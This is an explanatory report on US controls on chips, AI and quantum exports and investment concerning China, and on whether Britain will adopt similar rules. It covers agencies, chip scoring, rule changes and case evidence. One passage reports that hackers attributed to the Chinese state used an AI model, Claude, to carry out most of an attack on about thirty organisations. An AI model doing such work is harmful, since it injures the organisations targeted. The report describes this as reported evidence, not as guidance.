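# US controls on chips, AI and quantum technology for China, and whether Britain will join them

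## What are export controls and investment controls, and who runs them?

The United States restricts what its firms and citizens may sell, teach and finance in China in three fields: advanced semiconductors (computer chips), artificial intelligence and quantum technology. The Commerce Department and the Treasury run most of these controls. Commerce decides which goods and know-how may go to China, and the Treasury decides which Chinese technology firms Americans may invest in. The US government wants its allies to adopt similar rules. Britain already licenses exports of sensitive goods and reviews foreign purchases of British firms. The two countries have differed most over whether a government should also limit what its own investors do in China.

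### Controls on goods, on buyers and on investors

An export control is a legal rule that certain goods, software or know-how may leave a country only with a government licence. In 2015, for example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List because the university supported China's supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities. Listed exports to organisations on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Cadence Design Systems, an American firm that makes chip-design software, still sold the university design tools between 2015 and 2021. In July 2025 the firm pleaded guilty and resolved the criminal and civil charges for about $213 million, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research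 staff. The offence depended on who the customer was, as Cadence could sell the same kind of software to many other buyers.

Inbound investment screening is a government's review of foreigners buying into domestic firms. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this. It reviews only a small subset of foreign investments, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). In September 2017, on the committee's recommendation, President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, an investment fund backed by Chinese state money, from buying the Oregon chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion.

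An outbound investment control limits, or requires notice of, investments by a country's own investors in firms abroad. The American version is the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, in force since 2 January 2025. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, LLC put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was apparently lawful, but Amidi had to notify the Treasury, generally within 30 days of completion, and did not. The Treasury fined it $200,000, the programme's first civil penalty, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

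CFIUS reviews deals one at a time. The outbound programme has no such review, so investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, must be reported or is unrestricted.

Controls on outbound investment are by far the newest of these instruments. When Congress strengthened CFIUS and reformed the export-control law in 2018, some members also wanted to cover American investment abroad, but business lobbied against the idea and the final act diluted or dropped it. For several years afterwards, an American fund could in many cases finance a Chinese chip company that an American toolmaker could not supply without a licence. President Biden ordered the Treasury to close that gap in August 2023, and in December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act.

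### Dual-use goods, and exports without a parcel

Most of the items at issue are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A car factory, for example, may use the same type of laser that a weapons laboratory wants. Governments therefore seldom ban such goods outright. They list them by technical measurements and then decide who may have them. Some rules, called end-use controls, require a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item would not otherwise need one.

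Know-how is harder to police than goods because it can travel in an email attachment or in somebody's head. Export law calls it "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. *Deemed Exports*, East Tennessee State University's guidance for its staff, lists laboratory tours, telephone calls, shared computer files and visual inspections among the situations that can release it. The same problem arises when a supplier trains a customer's engineers to run a machine.

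Under the US doctrine of deemed exports, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. In an example from the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, an American who passes infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may need the same permission as for sending it to China. Employers petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether the job will require an export licence.

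The deemed export rule controls what employers show foreign staff, not whether they hire them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It does not apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents. For people with ties to several countries, BIS generally goes by the latest citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who left China and became British normally counts as British. Where a person's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

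The same principle applies outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in one country that receives controlled American technology and employs someone from another country, who is not a permanent employee and needs the technology for the job. Before sharing the technology with the employee, the firm must obtain any licence it would need to send it to the employee's country. A British laboratory working with American chip designs could therefore need the US government's permission before showing them to a temporary Chinese colleague in Britain.

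### Chips, models and quantum computers

Under these rules, an advanced chip is mainly a processor or memory chip fast enough for supercomputing and AI. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The leading designer of GPUs is Nvidia, a Californian company. American rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

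Making such a chip takes many specialised steps. Engineers lay out the circuit with design software. Machines then print the pattern onto silicon with light (a process called lithography), deposit thin layers of material and etch parts of them away. Finally, a packaging plant joins the chip to its memory. Very few companies have mastered any one of these steps. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. American and Japanese firms lead in much of the remaining equipment, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's leading chips. A newcomer would have to catch up on decades of engineering and then build a factory costing tens of billions of dollars. This concentration makes export controls powerful, because a handful of governments can together block sales of a tool that nobody else sells.

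A large AI model is software that learns from enormous quantities of text, images and other data. This training produces a set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to a user's input. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips weeks or months, so controls on chips also act as controls on AI. But the finished weights are just a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

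A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is always one or the other. A machine that uses many qubits together could solve certain problems far faster than any ordinary computer. One such problem is factoring very large numbers, and much of today's encryption relies on this being difficult. Qubits are fragile, and many designs work only close to absolute zero, so governments also control the supporting equipment. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), the EU's 2025 list includes quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems, signal amplifiers and probes for testing wafers at very low temperatures. As with chips, few companies make this equipment.

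### The agencies

In Washington, BIS writes the dual-use export rules, keeps the Entity List, decides on licences and pursues violations. The Treasury's Office of Investment Security covers both inbound and outbound investment. It does the daily work of CFIUS, a committee of several departments chaired by the Treasury. The office processes filings, negotiates conditions with buyers and checks that buyers comply. If conditions are not enough, the president can suspend or prohibit a deal. The law requires filing for only some kinds of transaction, so one team in the office searches for deals that nobody reported. Another, the Office of Global Transactions, runs the outbound programme, according to CFIUS's *OIS Leadership Structure*.

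The division of work between Commerce and Treasury is less clear than this suggests. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on Chinese firms' remote use of American chips. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff.

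In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) handles export licences. Some licences cover one exporter sending particular items to one named recipient. National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026) describes open licences, which any exporter may use after registering, for sending lower-risk goods to lower-risk destinations. The Investment Security Unit, in the Cabinet Office, is the nearest British equivalent of CFIUS. It examines acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review deals, impose conditions on them or block them.

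### The Wassenaar Arrangement

An export control that one country applies alone may achieve little, because a buyer who can get the same product from a second country loses only some time and perhaps some money. Supplier states have therefore long tried to agree on common control lists. During the Cold War they did so through COCOM, which targeted the Eastern bloc. Its 17 members dissolved it in March 1994, and in 1996 a group of 33 states, including Russia, started its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

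The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, not including China. They maintain a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods and technologies. Each member undertakes to control everything on both lists through its own law, but decides alone whether to grant a particular licence. According to its *About Us* page, the arrangement is "not directed against any state or group of states", which makes it an odd forum for controls that Washington aims at China.

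Members change the lists by consensus, so one refusal is enough to block an addition. The body that decides normally meets once a year, in December, and a new technology can take up to three years to be added, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member that keeps objecting, and any attempt would need the agreement of all 42 members, including the one facing expulsion.

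Russia has used this position since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Akin Gump writes that it has consistently vetoed additions to the list. Some changes still pass. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that in December 2025 the members updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. But these were mostly adjustments to existing entries, and countries have largely had to control the newer chip and quantum items by other means.

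During 2024 France, Britain, Canada, the United States and Japan all used national law to bring in their own controls on quantum computing and semiconductors. In 2025 the EU added a separate series of entries for items stalled at the Wassenaar Arrangement, and it added more chips in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the growing number of such controls to Russia's veto at Wassenaar. States can now move faster, but their lists no longer match exactly.

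### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

The dates for the American chip rules up to 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service. The dates for the investment rules come from National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the date of the latest chip rule comes from Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

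- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 9 August 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14105 on outbound investment.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip rules.
- March 2024: Britain adds controls on quantum computing and semiconductors.
- January 2025: The Treasury's outbound programme takes effect (2 January); BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule (15 January).
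- August 2025: BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
- 18 December 2025: The COINS Act becomes law.
- 26 October 2026: The Treasury publishes its proposed rule under the COINS Act.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 7 December 2026: Deadline for comments on the Treasury's proposed rule.

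## Why does Washington want to keep these technologies from China?

The US government fears that China's armed forces and intelligence services would use these technologies against the United States and its allies. It also argues that China has tied its civilian economy so closely to its military that an exporter cannot know which sales will end up in a weapons programme. It makes this case in the legal texts that create the controls, chiefly Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, which began the investment programme, and the BIS chip rules of October 2022 and November 2026.

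### The official argument

President Biden made the broadest case in Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). He found that "countries of concern", which the order's annex limits to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, have long-term strategies to advance the technologies that their military, spies and hackers need. He said they remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, and acquire and divert foreign technology. He also found that progress in chips, AI and quantum technology would give them the computing power to design more sophisticated weapons and break codes, and that some American investments speed up that progress. Biden called this an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the wording that US emergency-powers law requires, and declared a national emergency, which President Trump continued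 in 2025.

Biden gave few details. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given more ten months earlier, in the preamble to its first big chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Designers who cannot test a warhead must simulate it, using software that divides the warhead into many small cells and calculates how pressure and temperature in each one change from one tiny fraction of a second to the next. A faster computer can use smaller cells and work through more designs. China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, so simulation is important to its warhead designers. BIS also quoted a US intelligence forecast from April 2021 that China would at least double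 its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

The same chips train AI models, and BIS listed military uses for those too: quicker and more accurate decisions, planning and logistics, and autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals. In targeting, for example, software can search satellite and drone images for vehicles or missile launchers and pass the likely ones to a commander much sooner than a team of analysts could. BIS also said that China uses AI surveillance tools to track its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights", so the 2022 rule was based on human rights as well as security.

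By 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also worried about chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. It warned in the preamble to its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that models trained on rented chips could help to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons. They could also support coordinated cyber-espionage and sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

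Washington fears that China could use quantum computers to break codes, since a large enough machine could factor the numbers that protect secret keys. Nobody has built one yet, but an intelligence agency can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until one exists. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, believes that adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A diplomatic cable copied in 2026 might then be readable in 2040, even if new encryption were introduced in 2039.

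Quantum sensors get less attention. Biden did not mention them in the order, although the Treasury's later investment rule covers some with military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses. They use atoms to measure tiny changes in acceleration, gravity or magnetic fields. A submerged submarine cannot receive satellite navigation signals, and an enemy can jam them elsewhere, so a vessel or missile may have to work out its position by measuring its own movements. Small errors in those measurements build up, and quantum accelerometers could slow this. Sensitive magnetometers might also help to find submarines, because a steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. But the disturbance fades quickly with distance and the sea has magnetic noise, so a sensor that could expose submarines across an ocean remains speculative.

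### Code-breaking by AI

Until recently, public debate about code-breaking was mostly about quantum computers, but AI now offers a second route. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They described this as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*, The Record).

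Three days later Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, said in a joint statement with its rival OpenAI that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect America's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

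Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), who works on privacy and security, wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as far as the author knows, the people who know are sworn to secrecy. Soghoian also warned against confusing the secret findings with Anthropic's research, published on 30 November, on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum schemes.

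The findings strengthen the American case in one respect. If AI models can find weaknesses in deployed cryptography, the chips that train them matter for code-breaking. Biden had already linked code-breaking to advanced computing in general, but a sceptic could reply then that the danger depended on a quantum computer that did not exist. An earlier result suggests that the search itself can be cheap. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, for about $100,000 in usage. The expensive part was training the model, which takes the kind of chips that Washington controls.

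However, the joint statement does not indicate that China has found the same weaknesses, or that chip controls would prevent it from doing so. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Export controls also cannot take back knowledge of a mathematical weakness once a Chinese team has discovered or stolen it. The NSA and the companies recommend better encryption as the remedy.

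Switching to better encryption protects only what people send afterwards. For messages that China has already stored, the controls can only delay an attack until the secrets no longer matter. The switch should also make a Chinese quantum computer less useful for breaking codes, unless somebody finds a quantum attack on the new standards. Anthropic's November research described a method that a quantum computer might use against post-quantum encryption, though CBS News reported that such threats remain largely hypothetical.

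### Civilian buyers and American investors

Washington's fears about weapons and codes lead it to refuse chips even to a Chinese online shop, because the chips might not stay with the shop. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, China's civilian and military organisations are meant to share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping, China's leader, made this a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 he set up a commission, which he chaired, to direct it.

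BIS argued in 2022 that military-civil fusion made its older controls ineffective. Its rules on what Americans may do abroad had generally applied only when they knew their work was for a prohibited weapons programme or user. If a civilian firm bought equipment and a missile institute later used the chips made with it, without the American supplier's knowledge, the rules would not apply. BIS therefore began to require Americans to get a licence before helping China make the most advanced chips, even when they cannot determine what the chips are for.

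The controls reversed earlier practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Bureau of Industry and Security at one time waived licences for dual-use exports even to Chinese military firms, if the items were for non-military uses. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and such trade helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

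Specialists disagree about how well military-civil fusion works. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials overstated it, because much of the strategy was still an aspiration and many private Chinese firms took no part. This is good evidence against the claim that every Chinese company works for the army. But BIS's argument holds as long as an exporter cannot rule out a military user, which can be true even if most Chinese firms never deal with the military.

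The case for controlling investment is less obvious, since China has plenty of its own money. Biden argued that American money brings "intangible benefits": standing, managerial help, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier further financing. If a famous Californian fund bought 5% of a Shanghai chip start-up, for example, it might find the firm a head of engineering, introduce customers and reassure later investors unfamiliar with the company. Export licensing would not cover any of this if no controlled know-how changed hands.

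It is hard to measure how much such help matters, and Biden cited no case in which an American investor had advanced a Chinese weapon. He also called open investment a cornerstone of American economic policy and did not restrict most of it. He ordered the Treasury to ban deals that posed an especially acute threat and to require notice of others that might contribute to the threat.

### Public evidence of military use

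In October 2022 BIS relied heavily on its own earlier findings when it tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It added five in 2019 for their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second, and seven more in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programmes. Governments seldom publish the intelligence behind such decisions, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for these findings.

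Court cases provide stronger evidence. Cadence's guilty plea establishes that a Chinese military university obtained American chip-design software for years after Washington put the university on an export-control list, but not what its engineers designed with the software.

In 2022, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that they had identified 97 individual AI chips in public Chinese military contracts from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them. The number is tiny, and such records rarely show what the buyer did with the chips, but these contracts do show that Chinese military buyers wanted American chips and could get them.

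The evidence on AI models is newer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, into a chatbot for military use. The researchers had described the work in their own paper, so there is little reason to doubt it, but a research prototype is far from a system that troops use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work, and it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. That attribution rests on the company's own analysis. The hackers used an American service, so controls on shipping chips to China would not have stopped them.

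Huawei, which sells phones and network equipment around the world, features in both the civilian and military arguments for the controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that Huawei is a designated Chinese military company. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes advanced AI chips for Huawei. The Pentagon made the designation, and Huawei denies that the military controls it. A designation is weaker evidence than a contract or a captured weapon because it does not link a particular chip to a particular use.

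The evidence is most limited for quantum technology. Nobody has publicly shown that China has used a quantum computer to read a foreign government's messages, and the US controls on the technology are almost entirely preventive.

### Older chips and civilian uses

Most weapons do not need the chips that Washington restricts. A missile's guidance computer or an aircraft's radar often runs on chips designed many years ago, because armed forces value reliability and keep equipment for decades. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish American think-tank that warns against relying on Chinese supplies, says federal agencies use older, "foundational" chips to power advanced military systems. China makes such chips itself. Many of the nuclear warheads now in the US stockpile were designed in the 1970s and 1980s, on supercomputers slower than a modern phone.

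BIS replies that advanced chips matter most in the laboratories that design weapons and the data centres that train their software, rather than in the weapons themselves. It also gave one example from inside military equipment: a newer transistor design, gate-all-around, lets chips run 50% faster and resist radiation, which would suit them to defence satellites. I would not rely on that example, since few deployed systems use the design.

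The reply is strongest for AI, where a model's capability depends heavily on computing power. It is weaker for basic nuclear weapons, which several countries have built with far less computing power. Controls on advanced chips also do nothing about the missiles China already has.

The controls affect civilian users too, because a chip that can train a military model can also help a hospital read scans. BIS acknowledged in 2022 that chipmaking equipment serves communications, health care and transport. It held that nobody outside China can reliably tell military from civilian use, so the rules must be based on a chip's performance and destination.

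Washington has not kept to that reasoning. In the 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Earlier that year, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS had begun to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case, on conditions that included non-military use. Military-civil fusion is a poor reason for a blanket ban if exporters can verify such conditions. Otherwise, a customer could switch exempt computing from recommending videos to training models for the army.

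### Security, economic lead or containment?

Some critics believe the real aim is economic. They often quote a speech that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first big chip rule. Sullivan said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government worried only about particular weapons would have no obvious reason to want the largest possible lead.

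Later policy fits that reading. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from December 2024, identifies three aims behind the chip rules: cutting China off from advanced AI chips, stopping it from obtaining or making alternatives, and protecting American firms' revenue by still allowing sales of less advanced products. CSIS said new limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, were meant to degrade China's AI industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that month that it wanted to "impair" China's production of advanced chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, the bureau presented China's chip programme as a threat both to military security and to the technological leadership of the United States and its partners. The bureau's mission statement also lists "economic objectives" beside national security and foreign policy.

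Sullivan's defence in the same speech was that leadership in these fields is a matter of national security because so many other technologies depend on them. If nobody can foresee which use of AI will matter most in a war, a broad lead helps a country prepare for all of them. Some members of Congress agree. In June 2026, Representative Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed that Congress declare that AI is transforming the balance of power and that America and its allies hold an advantage in the technology it depends on. The first chip rules also cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets, which would be odd if the policy aimed only at profit. The weakness of Sullivan's argument is that it has no natural limit, because almost any industry that makes a country richer also helps it to arm.

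Washington's bargaining since 2025 has weakened the security case more than the speech did. In July 2025 BIS lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The next month it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service reports former officials' concern that Washington was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, which it had previously refused to do. Taking a share of the proceeds does not reduce any security risk from the chip. Supporters of the sales argue instead that Chinese firms which buy American chips will stay dependent on them. That is a strategic reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the chips themselves are dangerous.

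China's government calls the policy containment. It complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip rules in December 2022, and in March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Sullivan replied the following month that the controls were tailored measures covering a narrow slice of technology, not a "technology blockade".

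That defence suited the 2022 rules better than the later ones. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including nearly every major Chinese supplier of chipmaking equipment. By then Washington was trying to stop China from learning to make advanced chips as well as from buying them. But the United States still sells China older chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it has loosened some controls since 2025. "Containment" therefore fairly describes US policy towards China's advanced chip industry, but not towards its economy as a whole.

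Each government can cite the other's conduct to justify its own. In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, China announced that it wanted a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. But Rhodium Group found that American controls had since accelerated that campaign. China has also begun to use its own control over critical materials, through rules that apply abroad much as Washington's do.

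## How do the American chip controls work?

A Chinese company that wants advanced AI chips can try to buy them directly, or make them, which takes foreign machines, foreign memory and often foreign engineers. It can also order through a firm unknown to US authorities, or rent chips located in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written a control for each of these routes. It has revised the controls about once a year since October 2022, usually after a company found a way round the previous version.

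### How BIS scores a chip

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU that went on sale in 2024, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is that speed, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits, so 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The chip works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest counts. BIS does not count the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros.

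Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. Only silicon made with modern transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap older silicon.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density test stops chipmakers from avoiding the 4,800 threshold by splitting a design into smaller chips that customers could wire together. If Nvidia cut the H200's design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 3,958, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten chips, with a TPP of 1,583 each, to fall below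 the 1,600 threshold. Ten chips wired together would lose much more time moving data than one large chip does.

Some data-centre chips fall just short of these figures, and BIS requires sellers to notify it before exporting them to China. The same rule applies to the fastest gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, and the company made a slower version for China that scores just under 4,800.

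### Tools, memory, buyers and people

BIS controls chipmaking machines through both a list and an end-use control. The list names the machines that matter most for advanced chips, including certain lithography, deposition and etching equipment, and anyone sending one to China needs a licence. Under the end-use control, a supplier needs a licence to send any item covered by the American export regulations to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, even if the item is not on the list, such as an ordinary pump.

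In October 2022 BIS defined advanced chips as logic chips of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or finer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory of 18 nanometres or finer. A supplier can therefore ship the pump without a licence to a Chinese factory that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars, but needs a licence to ship it to one that makes 7-nanometre chips for AI. Some companies make both, sometimes on the same site, so the supplier has to find out which chips they make in each building.

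High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and linked to it by thousands of connections. AI chips need it because a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. The H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes per second from its memory, around fifty times as much as a good desktop computer. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in large quantities. BIS began to control it in December 2024, with a threshold low enough to cover every type then in production. The control applies only to stacks that haven't been packaged with a processor. After packaging, BIS judges the finished product by the processor's score, so for a while Chinese firms could still get HBM by buying weaker Nvidia chips.

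The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. In October 2023 BIS added 13 organisations for their work on AI chips, including the Chinese GPU designers Biren and Moore Threads, and barred chip factories anywhere from sending chips to listed parties without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A design company without a factory can therefore lose its supplier suddenly. The 140 organisations that BIS added in December 2024 included some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which CSIS explains as a way to deal with the risk of diversion. A listed company's managers can get around the list by setting up a new firm with a new name.

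The last of these controls applies to people. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help China make advanced chips, even if no American product is involved. Help includes shipping and servicing. Within days of the rule, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, BIS softened the rule for Americans who work for companies from the United States and close allies, because those governments had brought in their own controls. An American engineer who works for a Chinese chipmaker still needs a licence.

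### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS reasoned that training a large model takes many chips, which must constantly share their results. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly 600. Within weeks, Nvidia was selling the A800 in China, which had the same processor but a link speed of 400. It later did the same with the H100, naming the slower version the H800.

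According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS made two mistakes. It underestimated how easily a manufacturer could get round a limit on link speed, for example by understating the speed or selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. It also underestimated how far a company could get with large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. CSIS sees both as part of a wider habit of underestimating China. Its most dramatic example is from September 2023, when Huawei put a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC into a phone, although the tool controls were meant to keep Chinese factories well below that level.

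In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to more than forty countries, because it had seen Chinese firms use third countries to get them. The countries added included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS also began to consider where a buyer had its headquarters, so selling these chips to a data centre in Dublin with a parent company in Beijing now required a licence, just as selling to one in Beijing did.

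Nvidia answered with the H20, which came with HBM. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just under the lower thresholds too. The H20 is weak for training but good at running finished models, which depends more on memory. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia in an "is informed" letter that the H20 now needed a licence. Such letters let BIS control a product for one company immediately, without publishing a rule. A few months later BIS began to grant the licences in return for a share of the revenue.

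The December 2024 package dealt mostly with China's ability to make its own chips. Besides HBM and the Entity List additions, it added 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software to the controls, and it extended American jurisdiction to more equipment made abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a smaller change with wide effects. BIS now treats a software licence key as a new export of the software it unlocks, so a supplier that sold design software to a Chinese firm years ago may need permission to send this year's key.

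Factories outside China were another gap. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, may not know who will end up with them. In 2024 analysts found silicon from TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC for years. The order had reportedly come through another Chinese designer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging firms, which must now presume that a logic chip of 16 nanometres or finer is a controlled AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if the bureau trusts the designer, or if a trusted factory or packager vouches that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H200.

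The AI Diffusion Rule, from the same week, was the most ambitious of the controls. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, would have been able to buy almost freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could have bought nothing. Everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, would have faced limits on quantity, though a customer could have ordered up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS also proposed the first controls on the weights of advanced AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Chipmakers and some of the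 countries facing quantity limits had lobbied against the rule.

### Licences for the H200

Until 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused applications to sell advanced chips to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. Five weeks later, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

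The applicant has to meet several conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for the chip because of the Chinese order, and the order must not use up foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States.
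- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that nobody unauthorised uses the chips remotely, and military users remain barred.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, no company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country may control the laboratory, which may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

The volume cap rises with American sales, so it is looser than it looks. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Each H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of an H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could previously buy.

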